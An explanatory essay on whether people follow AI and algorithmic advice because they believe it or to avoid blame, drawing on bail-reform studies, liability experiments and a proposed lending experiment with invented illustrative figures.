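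These rulings don't measure how much using AI protects a lawyer from blame, because there is no comparison group. A lawyer who filed ten nonexistent cases without using AI would almost certainly have made them up on purpose, and a court would probably punish that more severely. Using AI makes it believable that the lawyer was careless and not lying, but courts still punish carelessness, and they don't accept the machine's mistake as an excuse for the person who signed the brief. Many of these lawyers probably used the software to save time and thought of it as an excuse only once they were in trouble.

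### What people expect and what they get

Lawyers and radiologists face almost opposite incentives. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, so courts have little sympathy for lawyers who don't, and those who expect an AI to protect them from blame for unchecked citations are mistaken. Nobody blames a lawyer for discarding an AI's draft. A radiologist can't look up whether a faint shadow is a bleed and has to decide without knowing. If the AI flagged the shadow, a jury can see the warning in the record, so radiologists have good reason to fear a penalty for overruling it.

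Radiologists have less reason to expect sympathy on the grounds that the AI missed the problem too. So far the evidence supports a reduction in blame only when jurors know that the AI is very reliable when it reports a scan as clear. In the experiment on selfish choices, advice reduced blame even though the people judging had no such information, but there the advice had encouraged the act being judged.

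In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible if an AI system caused harm, so many doctors don't expect the machine to protect them, though some may be too pessimistic. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

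Others may worry too little about overruling the machine. Radiologists interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon felt comfortable doing so. They expected no more liability than before. Bernstein's mock jurors would have been less comfortable with such disagreement, but they were judging American cases, and juries in England hardly ever decide medical negligence claims. If patients and other service users in the same study are right to expect less tolerance for errors as people come to trust the software more, the penalty for overruling it will grow.

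## Kentucky's bail judges: the same predictions with and without recommendations

Mock jurors blame radiologists more for overruling a correct AI, but that doesn't show whether people change their real decisions to avoid such blame. Some of the best evidence comes from Kentucky, which in June 2011 began giving bail judges recommendations based on risk predictions they could already get. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to estimate the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction.

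### Deciding bail by phone

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, then phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged crime. Within a few minutes, the judge decides whether to set money bail, which the defendant has to post to get out of jail before trial. Albright calls a decision not to require money "lenient".

The officer also calculates a risk score from twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case adds 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction adds 1. Scores of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge hears only the level, which predicts how likely the defendant is to be rearrested or miss court.

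Under the new law, judges received a recommendation to be lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants, but no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring formula stayed the same throughout the period Albright studied, from March 2011 to June 2013. Most new tools introduce a prediction and a recommendation at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed people's decisions. Kentucky introduced the recommendation with little or no other change.

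Legislators wanted a big change to reduce the number of people in jail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been lenient in only 32%. The recommendation for leniency covered scores below 14, whereas one that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. Judges who disagreed could still set money bail if they gave the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

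### What each theory predicts

If a recommendation affects judges only by giving them information about a defendant's risk, this one should have had no effect, since judges already knew the risk level. If it also makes a lenient mistake less damaging to the judge, judges should have become more lenient toward low- and moderate-risk defendants but not toward high-risk ones.

Albright's model of the second theory assumes that a decision can harm judges only by damaging their reputation. In an example with invented figures, a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the blame for it would do 10 units of damage to the judge's reputation. The expected damage from leniency is then 2 units. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would do 3 units of damage, so its expected damage is 1.5 units and the judge chooses it. If the legislature's recommendation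 takes away half the blame, the expected damage from leniency falls to 1 unit and the judge releases the defendant. Albright explains in McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

### Before and after the law

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who didn't. Anything that made Kentucky's judges more lenient in general, such as crowded jails, should have affected both groups, so Albright subtracted the change among high-risk defendants from the change among the others, a method called differences-in-differences. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%. The rise began when the law took effect and appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

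The law was about 150 pages long and made other changes too. It required the police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of people in jail. Albright excluded those offences, leaving about 131,000 cases.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had been free to ignore. Some judges may therefore have started using the predictions and the recommendations at the same time, so the 50% is an upper limit on the recommendations' effect.

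### On either side of the cut-off

Albright's other method, differences-in-discontinuities, uses defendants close to the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is about as risky as one with 14, but after the law, judges received a recommendation only for the one with 13. They were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient to defendants just below the cut-off than to those just above it.

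The recommendation can't explain that whole gap, because the risk level also changes from moderate to high at the cut-off. Defendants just above the cut-off were also more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60% against 40%). Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

| Cut-off | What changes there | Gap in leniency before the law | Gap after the law |
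|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | The risk level | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate to high risk | The risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

Albright used the top row to estimate how often judges used the risk levels before the law required it. Low- and moderate-risk defendants got the same recommendation, so only the risk level could affect the gap between them. That gap was 80% as large before the law as after it (7.9 divided by 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases.

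In the worst case for Albright's argument, the whole 6.5-point gap came from the risk level. If every judge had used the levels, the gap would have been 6.5/0.8 = 8.1 points, which leaves 12.7 − 8.1 = 4.6 points for the recommendation. So the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30–40% over the 16% rate among defendants just above the cut-off.

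The lower figure depends heavily on the 80%, which is uncertain because the data cover less than three months before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would show no effect from the recommendation.

The most convincing result avoids this problem. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour charge and a defendant with no risk factors. Judges could tell that these defendants were low risk, whether or not anybody mentioned the level. Yet the rate of leniency towards them rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Judges probably learned little or nothing about these defendants from the recommendation.

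### Other reasons to follow the recommendation

Albright's results are strong evidence that the recommendation affected judges' decisions in ways beyond providing information about each defendant's risk, but weaker evidence that judges were avoiding blame.

The recommendation may have changed what judges thought the risk levels meant. An officer who calls a defendant "moderate risk" doesn't give the judge a percentage. If legislators are willing to release such people without money bail, a judge might reasonably conclude that moderate risk is lower than it sounds. This explanation works less well for defendants with no risk factors, since judges already knew these defendants were among the safest.

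Judges may also have deferred to the legislature about what is right, which would be epistemic deference too, although Albright's first theory includes only beliefs about risk. A judge who used to set money bail out of habit might have come to agree with the legislators. Or the judge might have disagreed but felt bound by the law. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, is worded as a command: if a defendant is low risk, "the court shall order the defendant released". A later version on FindLaw also uses "shall" for moderate-risk defendants. Judges could easily override the recommendation in practice, but a conscientious judge has reasons to obey a statute that don't apply to a doctor using software. This is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the Kentucky result to other kinds of machine advice.

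The recommendation also made leniency easier, because only judges who set money bail against it had to give a reason. Saying "flight risk" takes little effort, so this is unlikely to explain much of the change. But a recommendation can become the default, and people may dislike departing from a default even when nobody would blame them. The formal model of deviation costs treats this dislike and the fear of blame the same way, so we can't tell them apart from judges' choices alone.

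Kentucky judges' use of the risk assessments rose sharply after the reform, then fell just as sharply while officials' support for the tool faded, according to Megan Stevenson's 2018 evaluation, as summarised in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024). The law was still in force, so a judge could still have pointed to it after a bad outcome. The decline makes more sense if judges had been responding to attention or pressure from court officials. Such pressure could be a deviation penalty, but it differs from the cover that Albright describes.

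A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Albright's result, because dropping money bail for people who would have paid it anyway doesn't reduce the number of people in jail. In Pennsylvania, judges hardly used a risk tool for sentencing. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, attributes this to local norms about pre-sentence reports, changes to the tool and poor communication with judges, not to distrust of the tool. Judges can't learn from advice or use it as an excuse if it doesn't reach them, whereas Kentucky's officers brought it up on the phone in every case.

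Albright has become more cautious about the motive. In the abstract of the 2024 version, the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges "by providing them reputational cover". In 2025 this became "by reducing their liability". The latest abstract refers only to "changing the cost of certain decisions" and to an effect through preferences. That wording would fit a judge who feared blame, but also one who felt a duty to obey the legislature or disliked departing from a default. It describes the evidence better, because the data show judges acting as if leniency had become easier but don't show why. It also makes the study less decisive about blame than the earlier abstracts suggested.

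### Elections and public anger

To separate blame from belief, we need cases where public scrutiny changed but the algorithm didn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* looks at bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. An approaching election doesn't make an algorithm more accurate, so a change in belief is an unlikely explanation. However, if judges got tougher on everybody before an election, their decisions would also have matched more recommendations to detain, even if they ignored the algorithm.

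Albright mentions a prosecutor in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after setting low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime. Critics complained partly that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. A judge who read about that case would have good reason to expect a penalty for deviating from a recommendation.

In the 2024 version, Albright also found that judges with more Black defendants responded less to Kentucky's recommendations. As a result, Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same scores. Albright suggests that judges expected less political cover in more racially mixed places. That may be right, but those judges might also have disagreed more with the legislature.

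Fear of blame could still improve decisions if judges' own reasons for overriding an algorithm are bad enough. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. But in the election study, pretrial misconduct rates barely changed when judges followed more recommendations, so scrutiny does not seem to have improved how they used the algorithm.

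### Immigration officers without a release recommendation

A few years after Kentucky added a recommendation to be lenient, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed one from the software its officers use to help decide whether to detain people facing deportation. Until 5 June 2017, the software could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. After that date it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell by about half, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%.

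The size of the effect fits Albright's result, but the effect is harder to interpret. ICE also changed how the software scored the risk of flight and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so Hausman can't say how much of the fall came from the missing recommendation. Officers also had other reasons to think their managers wanted more detention. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) quotes ICE's explanation that the change would bring its processes into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement.

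Before the change, officers overrode the software's recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never overrode its recommendations to detain. They might have mainly feared being blamed for a release, but they might also have favoured detention themselves.

Hausman cites an exception from research on criminal bail, in which judges overrode only 12% of recommendations to release but more than half of recommendations to detain. Judges are more independent than ICE officers, who answer to supervisors. After the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released somebody against the software's advice. Officers therefore faced a visible penalty for deviating, so the study is better evidence about obedience within an organisation than about trust in a prediction.

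### Judges' own accounts

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges who ran pretrial hearings in four large criminal courts in urban American counties, and also spent 50 hours observing one of the courts. The hearings typically lasted about five minutes. The judges gave several reasons for using risk scores, sometimes in the same interview.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Miller followed the score when considering release without money bail, because it would be "more accurate than your gut". Judge Brown liked to find out why a score was high, but relied on the number when there was no time to read the file. These are examples of belief in the score and of saved effort. Judge Hall came closest to admitting to blame avoidance when talking about releasing defendants whom victims wanted locked up: "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification".

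Several judges feared news coverage if someone they released went on to hurt somebody. Judges in one county talked about a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision that would appear in it the next day. Esthappan concludes that judges cited the scores when this was politically useful and set them aside when it wasn't, and that citing the scores let them shift accountability to the tool.

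But a judge can cite a score to defend a decision that the score didn't influence. Esthappan watched one judge detain a low-scoring defendant because the charge involved a gun with an extended magazine. The same judge had described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. If this judge had cited a score that happened to match the decision, the judge would have seemed to be deferring to the tool. Esthappan acknowledges that interviews can't measure how much the scores changed the outcomes.

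In an earlier national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the risk scores, while 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Some judges may therefore have followed advice they didn't agree with, though agreeing with a score isn't quite the same as agreeing with a recommendation.

Judge Hall's example also shows that people who want protection from blame may still be acting on their own judgment. Hall seems to have thought release was right, and used the score to resist pressure for a harsher decision. Before 2011, some of Kentucky's judges may similarly have thought that a first-time defendant should go home, but not wanted to be the only person responsible if something went wrong. Protection from blame would have brought those judges' decisions closer to what they already believed.

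## Experiments that could separate belief from blame avoidance

Albright could see what Kentucky's judges decided, but not what they believed about a defendant or whose criticism they feared. An experimenter can ask people what they believe and control who judges them. Irlenbusch (2026) argues in *Human Trust in AI* that experiments suit this subject because they can separate beliefs from preferences and vary people's incentives. Researchers can do this for advice in at least six ways. None of them rules out every rival explanation, so a convincing experiment would have to combine them.

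### Paying people for accurate beliefs

The most direct approach is to ask participants how likely an outcome is and pay them for accuracy. If advice makes more people choose the recommended option but doesn't change the probabilities they report, belief can't explain the change in choices. The people who judge the choice must never see the reported probabilities, because participants might otherwise report whatever makes their choice look sensible.

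The payment also has to make honesty the best policy. A popular method, the binarized scoring rule, asks for the probability *q* of an event and then gives the participant a chance to win a fixed prize. That chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. For someone who really believes the probability is *p*, the overall chance of winning is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²)

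The derivative of the chance of winning with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the chance is highest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 80% and reports 80% has an 84% chance of winning. Reporting 70% lowers that only to 83%.

The rule works less well in practice. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the exact chance that a computer had picked a red urn and then asked them to report it. When the students knew only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning, 21.7% of the reports were wrong. When they could see how each report affected their chances, 41.5% were wrong. These wrong reports tended towards 50%, probably in part because students were hedging. Reporting 70% when the truth is 80% lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red but raises it by 15 if it is blue. Agyeah,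 Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the shift towards 50%.

That pull could make people look more afraid of blame than they are. Suppose advice moves somebody's real belief from 50% to 80%, but they report 70%. A researcher would see a reported belief that had moved by 20 points and a choice that fits a move of 30, and might attribute the difference to blame. To reduce this problem, researchers can tell participants that honesty gives them the best chance and offer the formula to anyone who asks, which only one of the 60 students in that group did. Online, a plain question may be enough. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which elaborate payment methods didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

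Blame causes a harder problem. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that the standard methods guarantee honest reports only if money is worth the same to people whatever happens, and *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes this assumption as perhaps the biggest pitfall of paying for beliefs. A doctor who expects a complaint if the patient turns out to be ill might value a prize more in that case, as a consolation. If the prize is worth *k* times as much when the event happens, the best report is no longer *p* but

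*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If the doctor's true belief is 20% and *k* is 2, the doctor should report 33%. The researcher would then mistake the doctor's fear of a complaint for belief in the warning.

Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly paying each participant for either the choice or the belief report, but not both. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) gives an example where this doesn't distort the choice, as long as the incentives for the choice are strong enough relative to those for the report. If the evaluator's penalty applies only when the choice is selected for payment, a participant can't use the belief prize to insure against the penalty. Winning the prize could still make a participant feel better about a mistake.

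In the registered trial *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, people count objects in images, with and without an AI's recommendation, and face one of three penalties for a wrong answer. They also earn money for accurate beliefs about the AI's accuracy. If larger penalties change how often people follow the AI but not how accurate they think it is, something other than belief in the AI must cause the change. But these penalties aren't blame, because the fine for a wrong answer is the same whether or not the person followed the advice.

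### Letting the evaluator see the advice

A researcher can also keep the decision-maker's information the same and change only what the evaluator sees. If the decision-maker follows advice purely because they believe it, this change gives them no reason to act differently.

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, ran a similar experiment with 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork. The freelancers categorised images for $10, and an AI recommended an answer after they had given their own. An HR specialist's ratings would help decide which 30% of them got a second job at double the pay. For some workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's.

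Workers followed the AI less when the specialist could see whether they had relied on it, although they should have followed it more if it had mainly been a useful excuse. They switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers knew that the specialist was supposed to consider only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI.

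Workers apparently worried about seeming unsure of themselves. At the end of the experiment, they chose which trait the company should praise in feedback on their public profile. The share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more than average. Their worry about being marked down was justified, at least by their own behaviour. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, they penalised three extra uses of the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. In a companion experiment (Almog, 2025), concern about appearances reduced the use of AI even when no money depended on it.

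Visible advice can protect people from blame but also make them look dependent on a machine. These opposing effects could offset each other, so finding no overall effect wouldn't show that nobody cares about blame. Antoniou makes a similar point about algorithm aversion, where beliefs about machines and a dislike of them could in theory cancel out.

The Upwork experiment exposed workers to embarrassment but gave them very little protection from blame. The specialist saw only totals, so a worker couldn't point to the AI's advice to excuse a particular mistake. A better test of blame avoidance would show the evaluator one decision, the advice and the result, but hide the person's first answer, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the person had changed their answer to match the advice or already agreed with it.

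### Using advice that the decision-maker knows is random

Random advice can test for blame avoidance as well as anchoring. A researcher could give people a recommendation they know came from a coin toss, then check whether they follow it more often when their evaluator can also see it.

If the evaluator also knows about the coin, however, following its advice would not protect anyone from blame. Bernstein's mock jurors stopped punishing radiologists for overruling an AI once the jurors knew that half its alarms were false. People who care a lot about blame might therefore ignore the coin, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that they don't care about blame.

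The decision-maker needs to know that the advice is worthless while the evaluator has reason to respect it. Researchers can arrange this without lying by sometimes replacing a good model's recommendation with a coin toss and telling only the decision-maker when they do. They tell the evaluator only how often the system's recommendations are right overall. A decision-maker who follows the coin toss more often when the evaluator can see the advice is probably seeking protection from blame, because they have no reason to believe the advice.

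Some participants may doubt that the advice is random, as Schultze's work on useless advice suggests, so the computer could show them the coin toss. Others may feel dishonest using a recommendation they know is worthless as an excuse, though they would use one they half believed. The test would then underestimate how much avoiding blame matters in ordinary work.

### Drawing lots for who is liable

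Liability can be assigned by lot too. Suppose a decision-maker chooses between two options, one of them right. They earn £5 for a right decision, and a wrong one leads to a £5 fine. The decision-maker thinks the advice has only a 40% chance of being right. With these invented figures, their expected earnings depend on who pays the fine:

| Who pays for a wrong decision | Expected earnings from following | Expected earnings from overriding |
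|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £2 | £3 |
| The decision-maker | −£1 | £1 |
| The advisor if the decision-maker followed the advice, otherwise the decision-maker | £2 | £1 |

When advice is probably wrong, making decision-makers liable increases what they can lose, but overriding the advice is still the better choice. Following it becomes the better choice only if that passes the fine to the advisor. An experiment therefore has to make liability depend on whether people follow the advice, and comparing liable people with people who aren't liable would miss this effect.

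Liability can also affect belief, because people may reasonably expect an advisor who pays for mistakes to be more careful. To prevent this, the researcher should collect all the advice before drawing lots for liability, and tell participants so. The liable and non-liable groups should also do the same amount of work, unlike in Aschauer and colleagues' study, where managers who followed the forecast avoided a writing task. A machine can't pay for its mistakes, so someone else must, such as the company that supplies it, and participants need to know that the payer really loses money.

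Even a clear result would apply only to financial liability. A person who no longer has to pay for a mistake may still feel guilty about it, whereas paying may make the matter feel settled.

### Choosing for oneself or for somebody else

Experiments can separate blame by others from felt responsibility by comparing the choices people make for themselves with those they make for others, as Steffel and colleagues did with hotels. But people know their own taste in hotels better than their boss's, so the two kinds of choice also differ in how much people know. Asking people to predict whether a loan will default avoids this problem, because the loan is equally likely to default whoever's money is at stake.

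People may still try less hard with a stranger's money, or harder because they feel responsible for it. Asking them privately what they believe would show whether this changed their beliefs, and the time they spent reading would give some idea of their effort.

Deciding for others may make people less willing to delegate. Hüholt and Szech describe a study by Freisinger and Schneider of a hypothetical decision about layoffs, in which people acting on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to an AI than people acting for others. Interviews suggested that people delegated mainly to be relieved of responsibility. People acting for somebody else may feel they have been trusted with the decision and shouldn't pass it on.

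### Hiding what the other option would have produced

People can still regret choices they make in private, but they have less to regret if they never learn how the rejected option turned out. *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996) studied how the feedback people expect affects their risky choices, and the same approach would work for advice.

The experiment needs a task in which people can learn the result of the option they chose without learning much about the one they rejected. Lending is suitable because either of two borrowers might repay, so the result of one loan is little guide to the other. But if one of two diagnoses must be correct, a doctor who learns that the chosen one was wrong also learns that the other was right, and the researcher can't hide that.

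Researchers should allow for the possibility that people expect to regret either following advice or ignoring it. In five studies of human advice, *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Advice Taking* (2017) found that people expected to regret a mistake more if they had followed advice than if they had ignored it. Participants also considered their own first decision easier to justify than the advice. The larger the difference in expected regret, the less advice they took. Asking them to think of justifications for the advice made them more receptive to it.

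According to the abstract of *Kicking Yourself* (2025), people who compare the options side by side expect to feel less culpable for a bad outcome if they followed someone else. Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame* reports that people actually feel more culpable when they follow bad advice against their own judgment than when they choose badly by themselves. People choose based on how they expect to feel, so they might follow advice to avoid regret even though following it makes the regret worse.

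Hiding the result of the rejected loan removes both the regret of having ignored good advice and the regret of having followed bad advice. If the two regrets are equally strong, hiding the result will have no effect. A researcher can separate them by always revealing the result of the recommended loan. People who follow the advice then see only their own loan's result, while people who ignore it see both results, so only ignoring the advice becomes more regrettable.

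### A combined experiment

A single lending experiment can include all six manipulations. Each participant chooses between two real past loans on behalf of another participant, the investor. The investor receives £10 if the chosen loan was repaid and nothing otherwise.

1. The participant reads the records of both loans, privately picks one, and reports how likely each borrower was to have repaid.
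2. The computer assigns the participant to one of nine groups at random, explains the group's rules and shows any advice. Because the rules come after the first pick, they can't have influenced it.
3. The participant makes a final choice and reports both probabilities again. Half of them choose first and half report first, in case one answer affects the other.
4. The investor sees the final choice and the result, but not the first pick or the probabilities, and can cancel some or all of the participant's £5 fee. Each £1 cancelled costs the investor 20p, so investors have no financial reason to cancel anything. (The evaluators in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* also had to pay to punish.)
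5. The participant sees how both loans turned out. The computer draws lots to pay either the remaining fee or a £5 prize for the probabilities, under the binarized scoring rule.

The model's recommendations ended in repayment 80% of the time, and the coin's 50% of the time. Investors who can see the advice hear only the average across the three groups with visible advice, 70%. The results in the table are invented.

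| Group | What happens | Share choosing the recommended loan |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | The computer keeps the model's recommendation to itself | 40% |
| Private advice | Only the participant sees the recommendation | 60% |
| Visible advice | The investor sees it too | 72% |
| Private coin | Only the participant sees a recommendation they know is random | 53% |
| Visible coin | The investor sees it too, but doesn't know it is random | 61% |
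| Hidden result | Private advice, but the participant never learns how the rejected loan turned out | 56% |
| Compulsory reading | Private advice, but the participant must answer questions about both loans before the final choice | 58% |
| Liable supplier | Visible advice, but the model's supplier loses the cancelled fee if the participant followed it | 79% |
| Own money | Private advice, no investor, and the participant keeps the £10 | 57% |

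The main comparison is between private and visible advice. Participants in both conditions know the same things about the loans and the model, so the extra 12 points are due to visibility. This is a net effect, because some people may have rejected the recommended loan to avoid looking dependent on a machine. If that lowered the figure by 4 points, protection from blame would have added 16.

Private advice raised the share from 40% to 60%, but belief explains only part of the 20-point rise. People who ignored the coin would still pick its loan half the time, so the 53% in the private coin group suggests that 3 points come from a tendency to pick whatever the screen recommends. Hiding the rejected loan's result removed 4 points, so regret contributed about that much. Making people read both records removed another 2, which probably came from saved effort. This leaves 11 points for belief.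 The coin comparison doesn't capture the effect of saved effort, because people have little reason to stop thinking when the advice is worthless. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident.

This subtraction assumes that the motives' effects add up, and they may not. Showing the investor the coin's recommendation added 8 points, while showing the model's added 12. Fear of blame may have had more effect when people already half believed the advice, as with the doctor in the first example, who ordered a scan only because both motives were present. The private probabilities provide a check, because they should have moved enough to explain an 11-point change if belief is worth that much.

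The last two rows are harder to interpret. People followed visible advice 7 points more when the supplier was liable, which measures the effect of passing on a financial loss. People choosing with their own money followed private advice slightly less than people choosing for an investor. Those using their own money may have felt less responsible for the result, or less worried about accuracy because nobody was judging them.

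### How many people it would take

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding a real difference with a two-sided 5% test. If each person makes one final choice, telling 60% from 72% takes about 240 people per group. Telling 60% from 56%, the invented effect of regret, takes about 2,400 per group, and detecting the 2-point effect of effort would take about 9,500. Many studies that report "no effect" of regret or effort could therefore easily have missed one.

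Numerical estimates are more efficient. Suppose participants estimate what percentage of a loan the borrower repaid, and the researcher calculates each person's weight on advice. With a standard deviation of 0.35, the number needed per group to detect a difference of 0.08 is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.35² / 0.08² ≈ 300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. A difference of 0.08 is about half the gap Logg and colleagues found between how much participants relied on an algorithm's advice and on other people's when guessing a person's weight. The eight groups that receive advice would need about 2,400 decision-makers in total, plus investors.

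Testing whether visibility matters more for the model's advice than for the coin's would take more people. The test compares two differences, each with its own random error, so detecting a gap of 0.08 between them requires about 600 people in each of the four groups.

### A registered experiment on liability, auditing and appeal

An experiment now under way addresses part of this question. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) registered two studies in which people recruited online forecast product demand from two numerical features, some alone and others with an AI tool. The main outcomes are the weight given to advice and the accuracy of the forecasts.

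The first study varies trust and accountability independently. The researchers vary trust by giving participants different information about the AI's development, training data and reliability. They vary accountability by saying that either the participant or an outside Analytics Team is responsible for the AI's errors. If people follow advice only because they believe it, the weight they give it should depend on the information about reliability, not on who is responsible. If they want protection from blame, they should give the AI more weight when the Analytics Team is responsible.

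That prediction has a weakness, because the Analytics Team is also in charge of monitoring and correcting the AI. Participants could reasonably conclude that this oversight reduces the AI's mistakes. They might then follow its advice more because they believe it more, and the result would look the same as responsibility shifting.

The second study should help, because it splits accountability into three parts:

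- **Liability** is about who bears the blame for an error.
- **Auditability** is about whether somebody monitors performance.
- **Contestability** is about whether users can challenge what the AI produces.

If liability alone changes how much weight participants give the advice, belief becomes a less likely explanation, provided they don't assume that a liable team builds a better tool. Auditing could affect acceptance through either motive, because people may trust a monitored AI more or may worry that the monitors will notice when they ignore it. The effect of contestability is hard to predict. People who can challenge the AI might follow it more readily because they feel in control, or less readily because they would have no excuse for accepting a forecast they could have disputed.

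Each study plans for about 400 people, or 80 per group. With a standard deviation of 0.35, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about 0.155. In the first study, combining the two trust groups to test accountability would lower this minimum to about 0.11. Aghazadeh and colleagues' loan application raised the weight on an algorithm by 0.19. An effect that large should show up, but one of 0.08 would probably go unnoticed. The registration leaves the entry for the smallest detectable effect blank.

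The registered outcomes don't include private reports of how accurate participants think the AI is, which would be the most useful addition. The trial is due to run until December 2027, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

### Beliefs that protect the believer

Private belief reports can separate belief from blame avoidance only if fear of blame changes what people do without changing what they think. But people may come to believe whatever protects them. A manager who would be in trouble for overruling the software has a reason to decide that the software is excellent. The manager would then report this belief sincerely, even when paid for accuracy, and the researcher would count it as epistemic deference.

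Hüholt and Szech found signs of this in their donation experiments. People who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. People who could delegate only to another participant rated AI at 2.47 in both cases.

In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI gave as their reason that it would make a better decision, and 19% said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. These answers suggest that people delegate to machines because they believe in them and to humans to escape responsibility. But when a machine's ability is unknown, people who want to delegate anyway can also cite its better judgment as a respectable reason.

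The evidence is limited because the difference in ratings was small, nobody paid participants for accuracy, and participants gave the ratings after deciding whether to delegate. Some may have been justifying their choice to the researchers with ratings they didn't believe.

The lending experiment could provide better evidence because it randomly assigns whether the investor sees the advice, and so whether the advice can protect people from blame. If people whose investor sees the advice report a higher chance of repayment for the recommended loan than people with private advice, the visibility must have caused the difference. The coin groups offer an even clearer test because nobody has reason to think a coin can pick good loans. If making the coin's advice visible raises the reported chances, people probably believe the advice because it protects them from blame.

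Researchers could then estimate how much of the effect of visibility passes through belief. Suppose they tell some additional participants that the model is right more often, and this raises the reported chance of repayment by 4 points and the share choosing the recommended loan by 6. Each point of belief is then worth 1.5 points of choice. If visibility raises the reported chance by 2 points, belief accounts for 3 of its 12 points, and the other 9 come from people who act on blame without changing their minds. (These figures are invented too, and the calculation assumes that a convenient belief affects choices as much as one based on evidence.)

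Hüholt and Szech think that uncertainty about what AI can do leaves people free to think well of it. If so, giving people a detailed record of the model's successes and failures should shrink the effect of visibility on belief. Paying more for accurate reports should also shrink the effect if people are only saying what sounds good. If the effect persists despite large payments, they probably believe what they report. The computer could also log which records people open, because someone who wants to trust the model may avoid reading anything that might count against it.

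None of these experiments would detect whether fear of blame had produced a belief before the experiment began. A radiologist who has spent ten years in a hospital that punishes people for overruling software may now sincerely trust software everywhere. Random assignment would spread such radiologists evenly across the groups, and their trust would count as belief in every group. Comparing new staff at strict and lenient hospitals over several years would give some idea of how common this is, though people who dislike strict hospitals might not apply to them.

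An experiment also can't show which motive led a particular person to accept the advice, because it compares averages and each participant sees the advice under only one set of rules. A doctor who sincerely believes a warning can't check whether they would believe it as firmly if they couldn't be blamed for ignoring it.

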